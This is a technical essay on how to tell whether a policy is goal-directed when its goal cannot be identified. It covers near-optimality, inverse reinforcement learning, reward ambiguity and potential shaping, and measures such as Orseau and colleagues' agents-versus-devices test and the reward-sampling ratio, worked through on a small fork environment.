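# When a policy is near-optimal for many rewards: goal-directedness without an identifiable goal

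## Policies, rewards and what it means to have a goal

An onlooker can be fairly sure that someone who saves part of every pay cheque has a goal, without knowing what it is. The money may be for a house, a child's university fees or a period of unemployment. Saving now makes sense for all of these goals. The saver would act differently under each one only when spending the money, so until then the bank statements fit each goal about equally well.

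Goal-directedness is the degree to which behaviour is well described as the pursuit of some goal. Goal ambiguity arises when several goals fit the observed behaviour about equally well but would recommend different behaviour elsewhere. The saver's behaviour is both highly goal-directed and highly ambiguous. The ambiguity is hard to resolve because money helps with nearly any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and gives money as its first example, with a person under physical restraint as the opposite case.

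Philosophers, psychologists, economists and computer scientists have studied when an observer may attribute a goal to something. The question has become more pressing with AI systems that act on their own, since knowing such a system's goal would help predict what it does next. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

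### States, actions and rewards

Much of the formal work describes the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. For each state and action, it gives the probability of each possible next state. The usual toy example is a robot on a grid. The state is the square where the robot stands, the actions are the four directions, and a step into a wall leaves the robot where it was. "Markov" means that the current state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. If the robot can pick up a key to a locked door, the state must also include whether the robot has the key, because that determines whether it can open the door.

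A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action. It covers every state, including those the agent never reaches, so a film of one run across the grid shows only part of the robot's policy.

A reward function assigns numbers to states or to the moves between them, and the theory assumes the agent maximises their total. Definitions differ on where the numbers go. Turner and colleagues assign them to states, while *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) assigns them to a state together with the action taken there. The choice matters a good deal. Later rewards usually count for less in the total. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 three steps away counts for 7.29. Discounting also keeps the total finite in a process that never ends.

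Some papers use the term "utility function" instead of "reward function". A utility function may score a whole history at once, while a reward function scores each step and adds up the scores. The two are equivalent if only the final state is scored. Neither term implies that the agent represents these scores internally. A reward function in this sense describes what the behaviour would be good for, and it need not be the signal that engineers used to train the system.

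An optimal policy earns the highest expected total that any policy can earn. The survey asks for slightly more, namely that the policy do so from every state at once. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions and with discounting, such a policy always exists, and it never needs to choose at random. Real agents seldom manage this, so a looser notion is useful. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026), a work on games with very many players, gives the standard one. Write J(π) for the expected total that policy π earns and J* for the best achievable. The policy is near-optimal with margin ε if

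J(π) ≥ J* − ε,

and it is optimal when ε is zero. The margin means little without the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies as it was but doubles the gaps between them, so a fixed margin of 0.1 then lets in fewer policies.

An agent wants a terminal goal for its own sake, and pursues an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) suggests telling them apart by repeatedly asking why a person wants something. The questions normally end at survival, comfort or the absence of pain, since nobody needs a further reason to want those. In chess, winning is the terminal goal and capturing pieces is instrumental, so a sensible designer rewards a chess program only for winning. A program rewarded for captures might take pieces and lose the game.

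An agent's behaviour often doesn't show whether it values something for itself or as a means to something else. Arghal and colleagues placed a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, in a grid where a locked door blocked the way to the goal square and a key opened the door. The model fetched the key in every run, which is consistent with a model that cares only about the goal square and with one that also likes keys. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. They interpreted these pickups as distraction by an object that looks like a goal. Whether or not that interpretation is right, the first grid could not have raised the question, because fetching the key there was correct under either account. Saving money, like fetching the key, is a useful step towards many different goals. Instrumental convergence is the claim that a wide range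 of terminal goals favour the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources.

### When to ascribe a goal, and which one

According to Dennett, an observer is entitled to attribute goals to a thing when doing so successfully predicts its behavior. One can predict a thing's behavior from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, or by assuming that it will do what its maker designed it to do, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. One can also adopt what Dennett calls the intentional stance and treat the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what beliefs it ought to have, given its situation, and what desires it ought to have, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires.

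The predictions can be useful even when they are coarse. A chess player usually has many legal moves, and assuming that the player wants to win narrows them to perhaps half a dozen worth considering. A similar assumption about a stock trader's goal will not predict the day's exact orders, but it may well give confidence that this trader will not buy shares in utilities.

If we use the intentional stance carelessly, we can attribute goals to anything. Dennett's example is a lectern, which could be described as a rational being that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew that and could choose the belief and desire to fit. The test is therefore whether attributing goals to something improves on the predictions we could already make.

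In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) build directly on Dennett to turn that test into a number. They call a decision goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis that the system is optimising that function predicts the decision better than random guessing does. They want to measure goal-directedness partly for its philosophical interest and partly because many worries about harm from AI concern systems that pursue goals.

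Accounts differ on whether a goal-directedness score is a fact about the system or about the person measuring it. Dennett insists that adopting the intentional stance is a free choice but that its success or failure is perfectly objective. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that goal-directedness is an objective measure and hold that it indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. The two positions are closer than they sound. Once someone has fixed a list of candidate goals and a model of how an imperfect agent pursues them, the score is as objective as any other calculation. But two careful people may choose different lists, and much of the disagreement between rival measures comes from that choice.

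MacDermott and colleagues also distinguish between which goal a system is optimising and to what extent it can be seen as optimising a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older field, addresses the first question by trying to infer a reward function from behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues address the second. In their running example, cheese is placed at random to a mouse's left or right. A mouse that heads for the cheese every time is more goal-directed towards cheese than one that does so eight times in ten. Now suppose a heat lamp always hangs above the cheese. The first mouse is as predictable as before, and so just as goal-directed, but its goal could be either cheese or warmth. Both goals predict its movements equally well, and no number of further trials with the lamp in place will separate them.

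The degree to which an agent is goal-directed is also hard to measure. Arghal and colleagues note that an agent may fail at a task repeatedly because it lacks the ability, and that if we measure only behaviour, we can mistake this for the absence of a goal. For example, a mouse with a blocked nose may fail to find the cheese even though it wants it as much as other mice do.

Dennett also accepts that two rival interpretations of one individual may be about equally good and better than any others, but he thinks such radical rivalry, though important in theory, is negligible in practice for human beings. His discussion of thermostats suggests why. The control mechanism of a simple thermostat could also regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, and nothing in the mechanism determines that it is for controlling temperature. Adding vision to detect shivering occupants, some knowledge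 of geography and the job of buying its own fuel rules out other roles until, for practical purposes, only one is left.

This is a good argument when we have observed rich behaviour in many circumstances, but it is much weaker when we have observed only a little. The saver is a human being, as fully connected to the world as anyone, and we still can't tell from the bank statements what the money is for.

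### The fork example

A very small environment is enough to separate the two questions. The agent starts in a state with two actions. "Left" leads to a dead end, and "right" leads to a hub, where the agent picks one of three rooms, A, B or C.

| Where the agent is | Actions | Where they lead |
|---|---|---|
| Start | left | dead end |
| Start | right | hub |
| Hub | A, B, C | room A, room B, room C |
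| Dead end | A, B, C | dead end, whichever it takes |

Every run therefore contains exactly two decisions, the first between two actions and the second between three. An agent in the dead end still makes the second decision, but it has no effect. We include it because the highest score a policy can get on MacDermott and colleagues' measure grows with the number of decisions and the number of options in each. Without it, a difference in score between going left and going right might reflect only the length of the path.

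The agent is rewarded only for its end state, which is where it is after its last decision. The four possible end states are the dead end and the three rooms. Suppose the rewards are 1 for room A, 0.95 for room B, 0.4 for room C and 0 for the dead end. The optimal policy goes right and then to A. With a margin of 0.1, a policy that goes right and then to B is also near-optimal, as is one that goes right and tosses a coin between A and B, for an expected reward of 0.975, but a policy that ends in C is not. Discounting cannot change which policy is best, because every run ends after the same number of moves and the discount shrinks all four rewards by the same factor.

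Turner and colleagues illustrate their theorems with an environment similar to this one. Their agent can go left, go right or enter a terminal state that it can never leave, and the right side contains a copy of the left side plus further options. The fork keeps the terminal state and the uneven choice but removes the loops.

The environment has two adjustable parameters, the number of rooms, n, and the number of correct two-way moves needed to reach the hub, N. In the basic version, n = 3 and N = 1. With N = 4, the agent has to go right at four junctions in a row, and a left turn at any of them leads to the same dead end, where its remaining actions do nothing. The state then also records how many decisions remain, so that the agent has the same number of options at each step wherever it is. A run always contains N + 1 decisions.

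An agent that chooses at random reaches the hub with probability 1/2^N. This is one half in the basic version and less than one in a thousand when N is 10, so increasing N makes arrival at the hub harder to attribute to luck. Increasing n adds rooms that an agent might be heading for. The moves as far as the hub are the same whichever room the agent is heading for, so someone who watches only those moves cannot tell which room it is.

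Any measure of goal-directedness must restrict the rewards it considers. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* shows that if rewards can be given for actions, every policy is optimal for some reward, such as one that gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. The restriction here is that reward depends only on the end state. In the fork, this rules out a reward for the act of turning left but allows one for ending up in the dead end, even though that may seem an odd goal.

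## Why one policy fits many rewards

In the fork, an agent that goes right and then to room A may value rooms A, B and C and the dead end at 1, 0.95, 0.4 and 0, but values of 1, 0, 0 and 0 or 70, 3, 69 and 12 would fit its behavior equally well. Restricting rewards to end states rules out Shah's reward for doing whatever the policy does, but infinitely many others still fit. Most of the mathematics behind this comes from inverse reinforcement learning, and people accept it even when they disagree about how to measure goal-directedness.

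### The condition for a policy to be optimal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. They began with the easiest case, in which the observer sees the whole policy and knows how the environment works. Their answer uses the fact that a policy is optimal exactly when the agent can never gain by departing from it for one step and then returning to it.

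To put this in symbols, let R be the list of rewards, one for each state. Let P_π be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy π, and let P_a be the same table for an agent that takes action a everywhere. The condition, as Amin and Singh (2016) write it in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a,

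where I is the identity matrix and the inequality must hold in every state. The inverse is shorthand for a sum over time:

(I − γP_π)⁻¹R = R + γP_πR + γ²P_π²R + …

Let V be the discounted total reward that the agent can expect from each state if it follows π. Then P_πV is the average V of the next state if the agent follows π, and P_aV is the average if it takes action a instead. The condition holds when, in every state, following π leads to an average V at least as high as taking a does.

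For "right, then A" in the fork, this requires three inequalities. At the hub, A must be worth at least as much as each of B and C. At the start, A must be worth at least as much as the dead end. Any four values work as long as none is larger than A's.

The inequalities are linear and have no constant term, so if two rewards satisfy them, their sum does too, and so does any positive multiple of either. If a love of cheese and a love of warmth each explain the mouse's path, so does any mixture of the two. The rewards that fit form a cone, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) restricts this cone to a bounded set by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1. This fixes the scale of the rewards but still leaves a region of rewards that fit.

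The cone always contains constant reward. If every state gives the same reward c, then V is c/(1 − γ) in every state, whatever the agent does. P_πV and P_aV are then equal, so the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0 for every policy in every environment. An agent that doesn't care where it ends up might still go right and then to A.

An agent whose reward is constant is indifferent to what happens, so it may behave exactly like an agent that cares about something. Amin and Singh conclude that any method that always recognised indifferent agents would misclassify some agents that do care. Further observations don't help, because a constant reward fits those as well.

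Constant reward satisfies the condition because the condition allows ties. An observer who knew that A was the only best room could rule out constant reward, but watching the agent go to A shows only that A is one of the best rooms. An agent with two equally good rooms may pick the same one every time.

Ng and Russell call this large set of fitting rewards "degeneracy". They address it with heuristics that favour rewards under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives. In the fork, with rewards between 0 and 1, that means giving 1 to A and 0 to everything else. This may be a sensible default, but it is the researcher's preference. The behaviour doesn't support it, because an agent that values B at 0.95 would have done the same thing.

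### Changing the reward without changing the behaviour

The simplest change that makes no difference is to multiply every reward by a positive number α and add a constant c:

R′ = αR + c.

Amin and Singh compare multiplication to counting in cents instead of dollars, and the constant to income the agent gets whatever it does. They remove both freedoms by subtracting the lowest reward and dividing by the range, which turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). If two rewards attached to states still differ afterwards, they have different optimal policies in some environment. So this part of the ambiguity is only about units. The constant can matter, however, when the agent decides how long a run lasts, because an extra point per move gives it a reason to stall. This problem doesn't arise in the fork, where every run has the same length.

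Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a less obvious change, now known as potential shaping. Pick any function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state. Then replace the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Entering a state s′ adds γΦ(s′) to the agent's reward, and leaving it subtracts Φ(s′). The subtraction comes one step later, so discounting shrinks it to γΦ(s′) and the two cancel. Over an endless run, only −Φ of the starting state remains. The agent can't choose where it starts, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change. If a run can end, Φ has to be zero in the end states, since otherwise the amount added on entering an end state would never be subtracted.

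If γ = 0.9 in the fork, and Φ is 10 at the hub and 0 everywhere else, the reward for moving to the hub rises by 9 and the reward for moving on from it falls by 10.

| Route | Original rewards, move by move | Shaped rewards, move by move | Discounted total under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, A | 0, then 1 | 9, then −9 | 0.9 |
| Right, B | 0, then 0.95 | 9, then −9.05 | 0.855 |
| Right, C | 0, then 0.4 | 9, then −9.6 | 0.36 |
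| Left | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 0 |

The two columns of rewards describe agents that value very different things. With the original rewards, the agent cares only about where it ends up, and the hub is a place to pass through. With the shaped rewards, it values being at the hub and dislikes leaving. The agent's behaviour in this environment can't show which description is right, or whether the agent values keeping its options open as an end in itself. The rule that only end states carry reward excludes the shaped rewards, but that rule is the observer's assumption.

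Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from rescaling, shaping is the only change to the reward guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy when nothing further is known about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the result for added rewards to certain kinds of partial knowledge about how the environment moves. In a single known environment, far more changes leave the optimal policy the same, so an observer has a much harder time identifying the reward. In the fork, for example, lowering C from 0.4 to 0.1 is neither shaping nor rescaling, but the best policy is still to go right and then to A.

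### What different kinds of data can separate

How much ambiguity remains about the reward depends on the kind of data the observer sees. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) treat a data source as a function f that takes the agent's true reward and returns what an observer would learn from unlimited data from that source. Two rewards belong to the same class when f returns the same result for both, so no amount of data from that source can distinguish them.

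Suppose the data consist of every optimal action in every state. An observer then learns which actions are best but not how much worse the others are. Skalse and colleagues describe exactly which rewards fit these data. Each state can be given any new value, provided that the rewards make the best actions achieve that value and all other actions fall short of it. They can fall short by any amount, so C can be worth 0.4, 0.1 or 0.99.

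An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its rewards than a perfect agent does. A common model of such an agent is the Boltzmann-rational policy, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × advantage). The advantage is the action's value minus the best action's value, so it is zero or negative, and β sets how reliable the agent is. With β = 10 and the fork's usual rewards, an agent at the hub goes to A about 62% of the time, to B about 38% and to C less than 1%. Someone who knows β can calculate from these frequencies that B is worth 0.05 less than A. A perfect agent always goes to A, so its behaviour doesn't show whether B is worth more than C.

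Skalse and colleagues show that only two kinds of change to the reward leave a Boltzmann-rational agent's behaviour unchanged. One is potential shaping. The other, which they call S′-redistribution, applies when an action has several possible outcomes. Only the average reward over those outcomes affects behaviour, so reward can move from one outcome to another as long as the average stays the same. S′-redistribution also lets the rewards for impossible transitions take any value.

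This inference requires strong assumptions. Doubling all the rewards and halving β gives the same frequencies, so an observer who doesn't know β can't determine the scale of the rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a wrong guess at β still gives the right ranking of policies, but that this doesn't hold for any other error in the Boltzmann model. People are not Boltzmann-rational, so inferences from their behavior are less well supported than the theorems.

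A reward can fit an agent's behaviour perfectly without revealing its goal. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) considers a closely related noisy agent and shows that using the logarithm of the agent's probability of taking each action as the reward always reproduces its behaviour exactly. This reward is a probabilistic version of Shah's, and it fits because it only restates the behaviour.

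Preferences can reveal more about a reward than actions do. Skalse and colleagues find that if a noisy judge compares short stretches of behaviour, and the observer knows how the noise works, unlimited comparisons determine the reward for every possible move. The judge confuses close alternatives more often than distant ones, so the rate of mistakes measures the gap between them. Comparisons without noise reveal less because they give only an order. If someone always ranks A above B and B above C, we still can't tell whether they would trade a certain B for a coin toss between A and C.

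### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

An observer often doesn't need to know the exact reward. Skalse and colleagues represent the later use of the reward by another function, g, which might return the policy that someone plans to compute from it. The ambiguity is harmless if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Two rewards must lead to the same later decision if we cannot use the data to distinguish them. If we want a robot to copy an expert in the expert's own workshop, it doesn't matter whether the robot learns the expert's reward or a shaped version of it.

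Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in an environment the same way exactly when shaping, positive rescaling and S′-redistribution can turn one into the other. The rewards that fit a Boltzmann-rational agent's behavior differ only by these transformations, so an observer who has the right model recovers the agent's full ranking of policies in that environment. The fact that infinitely many rewards fit is therefore not by itself a reason to give up on inferring what the agent prefers.

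Optimal behaviour reveals less than an agent's full ranking of the outcomes. Suppose one agent has the fork's usual rewards, while another values A at 1, B at 0, C at 0.9 and the dead end at 0.2. Both go right and then to A, so mistaking one agent for the other doesn't make predictions worse while A stays open. If the door to A is locked, the first agent goes to B and the second to C. The ambiguity about their goals already existed, but it became harmful only when those goals led to different choices.

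An observer who has seen only the agent's moves towards the hub doesn't know which room it wants. This doesn't make it harder to predict another move to the right, but it does make it harder to predict the agent's choice at the hub.

Skalse and Abate show how bad this can get when conditions change. If the potential at the hub in the fork example is −10 and γ = 0.9, moving to the hub gives a reward of −9 and moving on to A gives 11, for a discounted total of −9 + 0.9 × 11 = 0.9, as before. If the agent then discounts by 0.8 while the shaped reward stays the same, the total for going right and then to A becomes −9 + 0.8 × 11 = −0.2, which is worse than the 0 it gets for going left. Under the original reward, the total for going right and then to A would still be 0.8. An observer who had settled on the shaped reward would predict that a slightly less patient agent goes to the dead end.

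A change in how the environment works can also make rewards that fit the same behaviour favour different actions. In another of their examples, an agent moves on a slippery grid, where a step to the right lands it straight to the right or on either of the two diagonals, with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome has the same average as −1 for the straight step and 2 for each diagonal one. If leftward steps get the same rewards with the signs reversed, behaviour on the slippery grid cannot distinguish the two schemes. If the grid stops being slippery and every step goes straight, the first scheme favours going right and the second favours going left.

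Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of failure is possible however small the change in the environment, and that the inferred reward can then be as far from the true one as their measure of distance allows. These worst-case results show that some fitting reward goes badly wrong, but a sensible observer might never choose that reward. For example, a reward that subtracts 9 for entering the hub and adds 11 for leaving it would be a strange one for a creature to have. Skalse and Abate accept that inference improves if the true reward is probably simple and the observer looks for simple rewards. The slippery-floor result also depends on letting the reward vary with where a move happens to land, as Skalse and colleagues had already noted.

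I would not put much weight on the strange rewards, but the problem remains without them. A reward for cheese is about as simple as a reward for warmth, and the same is true of room A and room B. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) starts from the point that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Seeing the agent in a second environment can narrow down the possible rewards, and Amin and Singh let the observer choose that environment.

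### What near-optimality adds

So far we have assumed that the agent is either perfect or noisy in a precisely known way. If we assume only that its total reward is within some margin ε of the best possible, the inequalities loosen. In the fork, "right, then A" is now near-optimal even if A is worth up to ε less than the best end state. More rewards therefore fit the policy, and we can calculate how much the set grows.

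Draw the four end-state rewards independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and measure the margin on these rewards before discounting. Write x for the reward of A. The policy is within ε of optimal if each of the other three rewards is at most x + ε. For each one the probability of this is x + ε, or 1 if x + ε exceeds 1. All three pass with probability (x + ε)³ when x is below 1 − ε, and with certainty when x is above it. Averaging over x gives

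∫₀^(1−ε) (x + ε)³ dx + ε = (1 − ε⁴)/4 + ε.

The probability is 1/4 when ε = 0, because each of the four end states is equally likely to be the best. It rises to 0.34998 when ε = 0.1 and to 0.4496 when ε = 0.2.

Going right on the first move rules out a near-optimal result only if the dead end is worth over ε more than every room. If the dead end is worth y, the probability of this is (y − ε)³ for y above ε. Averaging over y gives (1 − ε)⁴/4.

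| Margin ε | Draws for which "right, then A" is near-optimal | Draws for which going right still allows a near-optimal result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 35% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 90% |

By symmetry, the middle column also applies to the policies that end in B, in C or in the dead end. Each of the four end states is within 0.1 of the best in 35% of draws, so a draw has on average 4 × 0.35 = 1.4 such end states. At a margin of 0.2 the average is 1.8. An observer who sees the agent choose A can no longer conclude that A is its favourite, because in many draws A is within the margin but another end state is better. In about 0.4% of draws all four rewards lie within 0.1 of one another, so every policy is near-optimal, as it is with constant reward.

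The effect is proportionally larger with more rooms. With n rooms, the formula becomes (1 − ε^(n+1))/(n + 1) + ε. For 99 rooms, "right, then A" is optimal for 1% of draws but within 0.1 of optimal for 11%. For most of the rewards that fit, A is not the best room.

The 25% holds for any way of drawing the rewards that treats the four end states alike and never produces ties, not just the uniform distribution. The 35% and 45% depend on the uniform distribution and on the scale of the rewards, which is why *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* fixes the scale before comparing degrees of suboptimality.

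### How little an option-keeping move reveals

Information theory gives another way to compare the first move with the complete policy. Suppose the agent wants exactly one of the n + 1 end states, the observer considers each equally likely, and the agent makes no mistakes. The observer's uncertainty is log₂(n + 1) bits, where one bit is the amount that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. When the agent goes right, the dead end drops out and n equally likely rooms remain, so the uncertainty falls to log₂ n bits. The move has revealed the difference,

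log₂(n + 1) − log₂ n = log₂((n + 1)/n).

With 3 rooms, seeing the agent move toward the rooms provides 0.415 bits of information about its goal, out of an initial uncertainty of 2 bits. With 99 rooms, it provides 0.0145 bits out of about 6.64. A move reveals less about the agent's goal when it serves more possible goals. A left turn would have identified the goal, because only an agent that wants the dead end has a reason to turn left.

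A longer path to the hub doesn't change this. With N = 10 the agent must go right ten times in a row, and the ten moves together still reveal 0.415 bits about which of the four end states is its goal. The extra moves are only further evidence that the agent isn't moving at random. Measures such as maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which MacDermott and colleagues propose, are designed to detect this kind of evidence.

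Mistakes reduce the information further. If the agent takes the wrong turn at the start one time in ten, a move to the right no longer rules out the dead end. The dead end's probability falls from 25% to about 3.6%, and the observer gains only 0.25 bits.

An agent that makes no mistakes reveals log₂ n bits about its goal when it chooses among the n rooms at the hub, which is 1.585 bits for 3 rooms and about 6.63 for 99. A first move can be best for most goals even when the policy it belongs to is not. With 99 rooms and rewards drawn at random, going right is the best first move for 99% of draws, but going right and then to A is the best policy for only the 1% of draws in which A has the highest reward.

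## The view that fitting many rewards is a sign of goal-directedness

An observer who sees an agent head for a hub with 99 rooms learns almost nothing about which room it wants, but can still assess whether it wants any of them. The observer can calculate, for each room, how probable the behaviour would be if the agent wanted that room, then average the results, weighting each goal by how plausible it was beforehand. This average is the probability of the behaviour if the agent has some goal, which the observer can compare with its probability if the agent has none.

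Averaging also penalizes inventing a goal after the fact. Dennett's lectern looks like an agent only because we chose its desire after seeing it stand still. If we start with 100 equally weighted goals and only one predicts the behaviour, its success counts for a hundredth of the average, but if all 100 predict it, the average is as high as for any single goal. So behaviour that serves many goals can be good evidence that a system has a goal, even though it is poor evidence of which one.

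### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) made this comparison precise. They describe a system as a device by predicting its next action directly from its past observations and actions, and as an agent by assuming a goal and working out the actions from that. Any system can be described both ways, so they compare how well each description predicts its actions. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, and a wish to reach the ground does not. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but it is much easier to say that it wants to win than to list its weights.

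Let M_g be the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the candidate goals, and M_d the same probability averaged over all the candidate devices. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device sees only what is directly in front of it and remembers only its last move. It can therefore face 24 situations, with four possible moves in each, which gives more than 10¹⁴ possible rules. An agent wants one of the balloons and knows the way to it, but makes a wrong move with some probability ε. The observer doesn't know ε and averages over every value from 0 to 1.

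Suppose there is always a single best move towards a balloon, and the system makes it 20 times in a row. Averaging (1 − ε)²⁰ over ε gives 1/21, while random moves would produce this path less than once in a trillion tries. If the path is best for only one of the four balloons, M_g is about 1/84, because that goal has a weight of a quarter. If it is best for all four, M_g is 1/21. The path is therefore about four times stronger as evidence that the system has a goal when it fits all four balloons, even though it doesn't show which balloon is the goal.

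The results for six paths are below. The numbers are negative natural logarithms of M_d and M_g, so a lower number means a better prediction, and a difference of one point means a factor of about 2.7.

| What the system did | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
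| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then turned and went to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device, narrowly |

The clumsy path to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of agency (odds of nearly 100,000 to 1) than the perfect path to the magenta one (about 940 to 1). The blue balloon was hard to reach, so a system without a goal would have been unlikely to get there even by a bad route.

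In the fifth case, Orseau and colleagues allow the agent's goal to change with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. Without this, the agent description scores 92.1, which is worse than the device description. Between steps 3 and 19, the evidence counted against the magenta balloon as the goal but did not show which of the other three the system was pursuing. The final classification of the system as an agent did not depend on identifying its goal during those steps.

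The random walk shows a weakness in comparing only two hypotheses. A model that chose evenly among four moves would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than either description's score. The formula still gives a 92% probability that the system is a device, because it divides all the probability between the two descriptions even when both fit poorly.

The verdict also depends on which devices the observer considers and how much weight each one gets. One general approach is to include every rule a computer could carry out and give shorter programs more weight. But any agent can then be rewritten as a device whose program contains a planner and a goal. The planner has a fixed length, so the agent description can never beat the device description by more than a fixed amount, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing programs for their running time. Everything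 might then look like an agent, because agents aren't penalized for the time they spend planning. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest counting the length of a goal's description twice. I find it hard to see how anyone could say what the right penalty for planning is. They accept that the answer is subjective, which is why they call their definition relative.

### The reward-sampling ratio

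A simpler measure uses randomly drawn rewards instead of the list of goals. Dylan Xu developed it with Richard Ngo and Martín Soto in early 2024, and *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) extended the work later that year. Xu and Rivera call a policy goal-directed if we can model it well as near-optimal for many reward functions, particularly sparse ones, which reward only a few states or moves.

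The measure compares two ways of generating a policy in the same environment. One is to choose an action at random in every state. The other is to draw a random reward for every possible move, uniformly between −1 and 1, and then take a policy that is optimal for those rewards. The reward-sampling ratio of a policy π is

G(π) = P(π | random reward, then an optimal policy) / P(π | random policy).

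For example, suppose there are two places, A and B, and at each step the agent either stays where it is or moves to the other. There are four policies, so a random draw produces each with probability 1/4. If each place has a random reward, the optimal policy is to go to the place with the higher reward and stay there. The policy that settles at A and the one that settles at B are each optimal half the time, so each has a ratio of 1/2 to 1/4, or 2. The other two policies, always staying and always moving, are optimal only when the rewards tie, so they have a ratio of 0.

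The four ratios average to 1. This is true in any environment because the policies' probabilities add up to 1 however we generate them, so a policy can score high only if others score low.

The ratio depends on both how many rewards a policy fits and how many other policies fit each of those rewards, because policies that fit the same reward share its probability. A reward adds most to a policy's score when few other policies fit it. A constant reward fits every policy, so it amounts to choosing a policy at random and pulls every score towards 1.

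The same is true when we include near-optimal policies. In the fork, allowing a margin means that more rewards fit "right, then A", but more rewards also fit the policies that lead to the other end states. If we choose evenly among the policies within the margin, widening it moves all the ratios towards 1, and they all equal 1 once it includes every policy. Including near-optimal policies therefore makes the measure more realistic but less useful for telling policies apart.

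The ratio is a Bayes factor, which is the number by which evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the policy came from a random reward and that it came from a random choice of actions:

odds after seeing the policy = odds before × G(π).

If one in a thousand policies in some population came from a reward, a policy with a ratio of 100 has only about a 9% chance of having come from a reward. We therefore can't conclude from a high ratio that a system is probably an agent without specifying how common agents are.

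This is Orseau and colleagues' comparison with random rewards in place of the balloons and random policies in place of the devices. But random policies are a much weaker alternative than devices. The devices give running in circles a high probability because a simple reaction produces it. A uniform draw gives that simple habit no more probability than any scrambled set of actions, so a habit can get a high ratio just because it resembles an optimal policy for some rewards. Xu and Rivera themselves call the device mixture more elegant. Calculating the ratio also requires the whole policy, including what the agent would do in places it never visits, whereas Orseau and colleagues need only a path.

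### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

We can count four policies by hand, but with 10 states and 4 actions there are 4¹⁰, or just over a million, and most will not turn up even once in thousands of draws. Tiny changes in the rewards also matter. If two routes to the same place are equally good, slightly increasing the reward on one makes half of the optimal policies suboptimal.

Xu and Rivera therefore estimate the ratio indirectly. They generate equal numbers of policies by each method, label them, and train a classifier to guess the label. Let p be the probability the classifier gives that a policy came from a reward. Because the two kinds are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

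G(π) = p / (1 − p).

A policy that the classifier puts at 90% gets an estimated ratio of 9, and one that it puts at 50% gets a ratio of 1. A classifier can score policies that weren't in its training data, but the scores depend on whatever features it has learned. If it uses only how often a policy stays put, it gives the same score to all policies that stay put equally often, even when their true ratios are very different.

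Xu and Rivera add a version for sparse rewards. It picks a number of moves at random, gives those moves random rewards and gives all the others zero or nearly zero. They treat sparsity as a simple stand-in for simplicity, since a reward that mentions three moves takes less describing than one that mentions forty. It should also favour far-sighted policies, because an agent has to travel to reach the few moves that pay. One can compare sparse-reward policies with random ones, or with policies for dense rewards, which fall on every state or move. The comparisons fit together by multiplication:

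P(π | sparse) / P(π | random) = [P(π | sparse) / P(π | dense)] × [P(π | dense) / P(π | random)].

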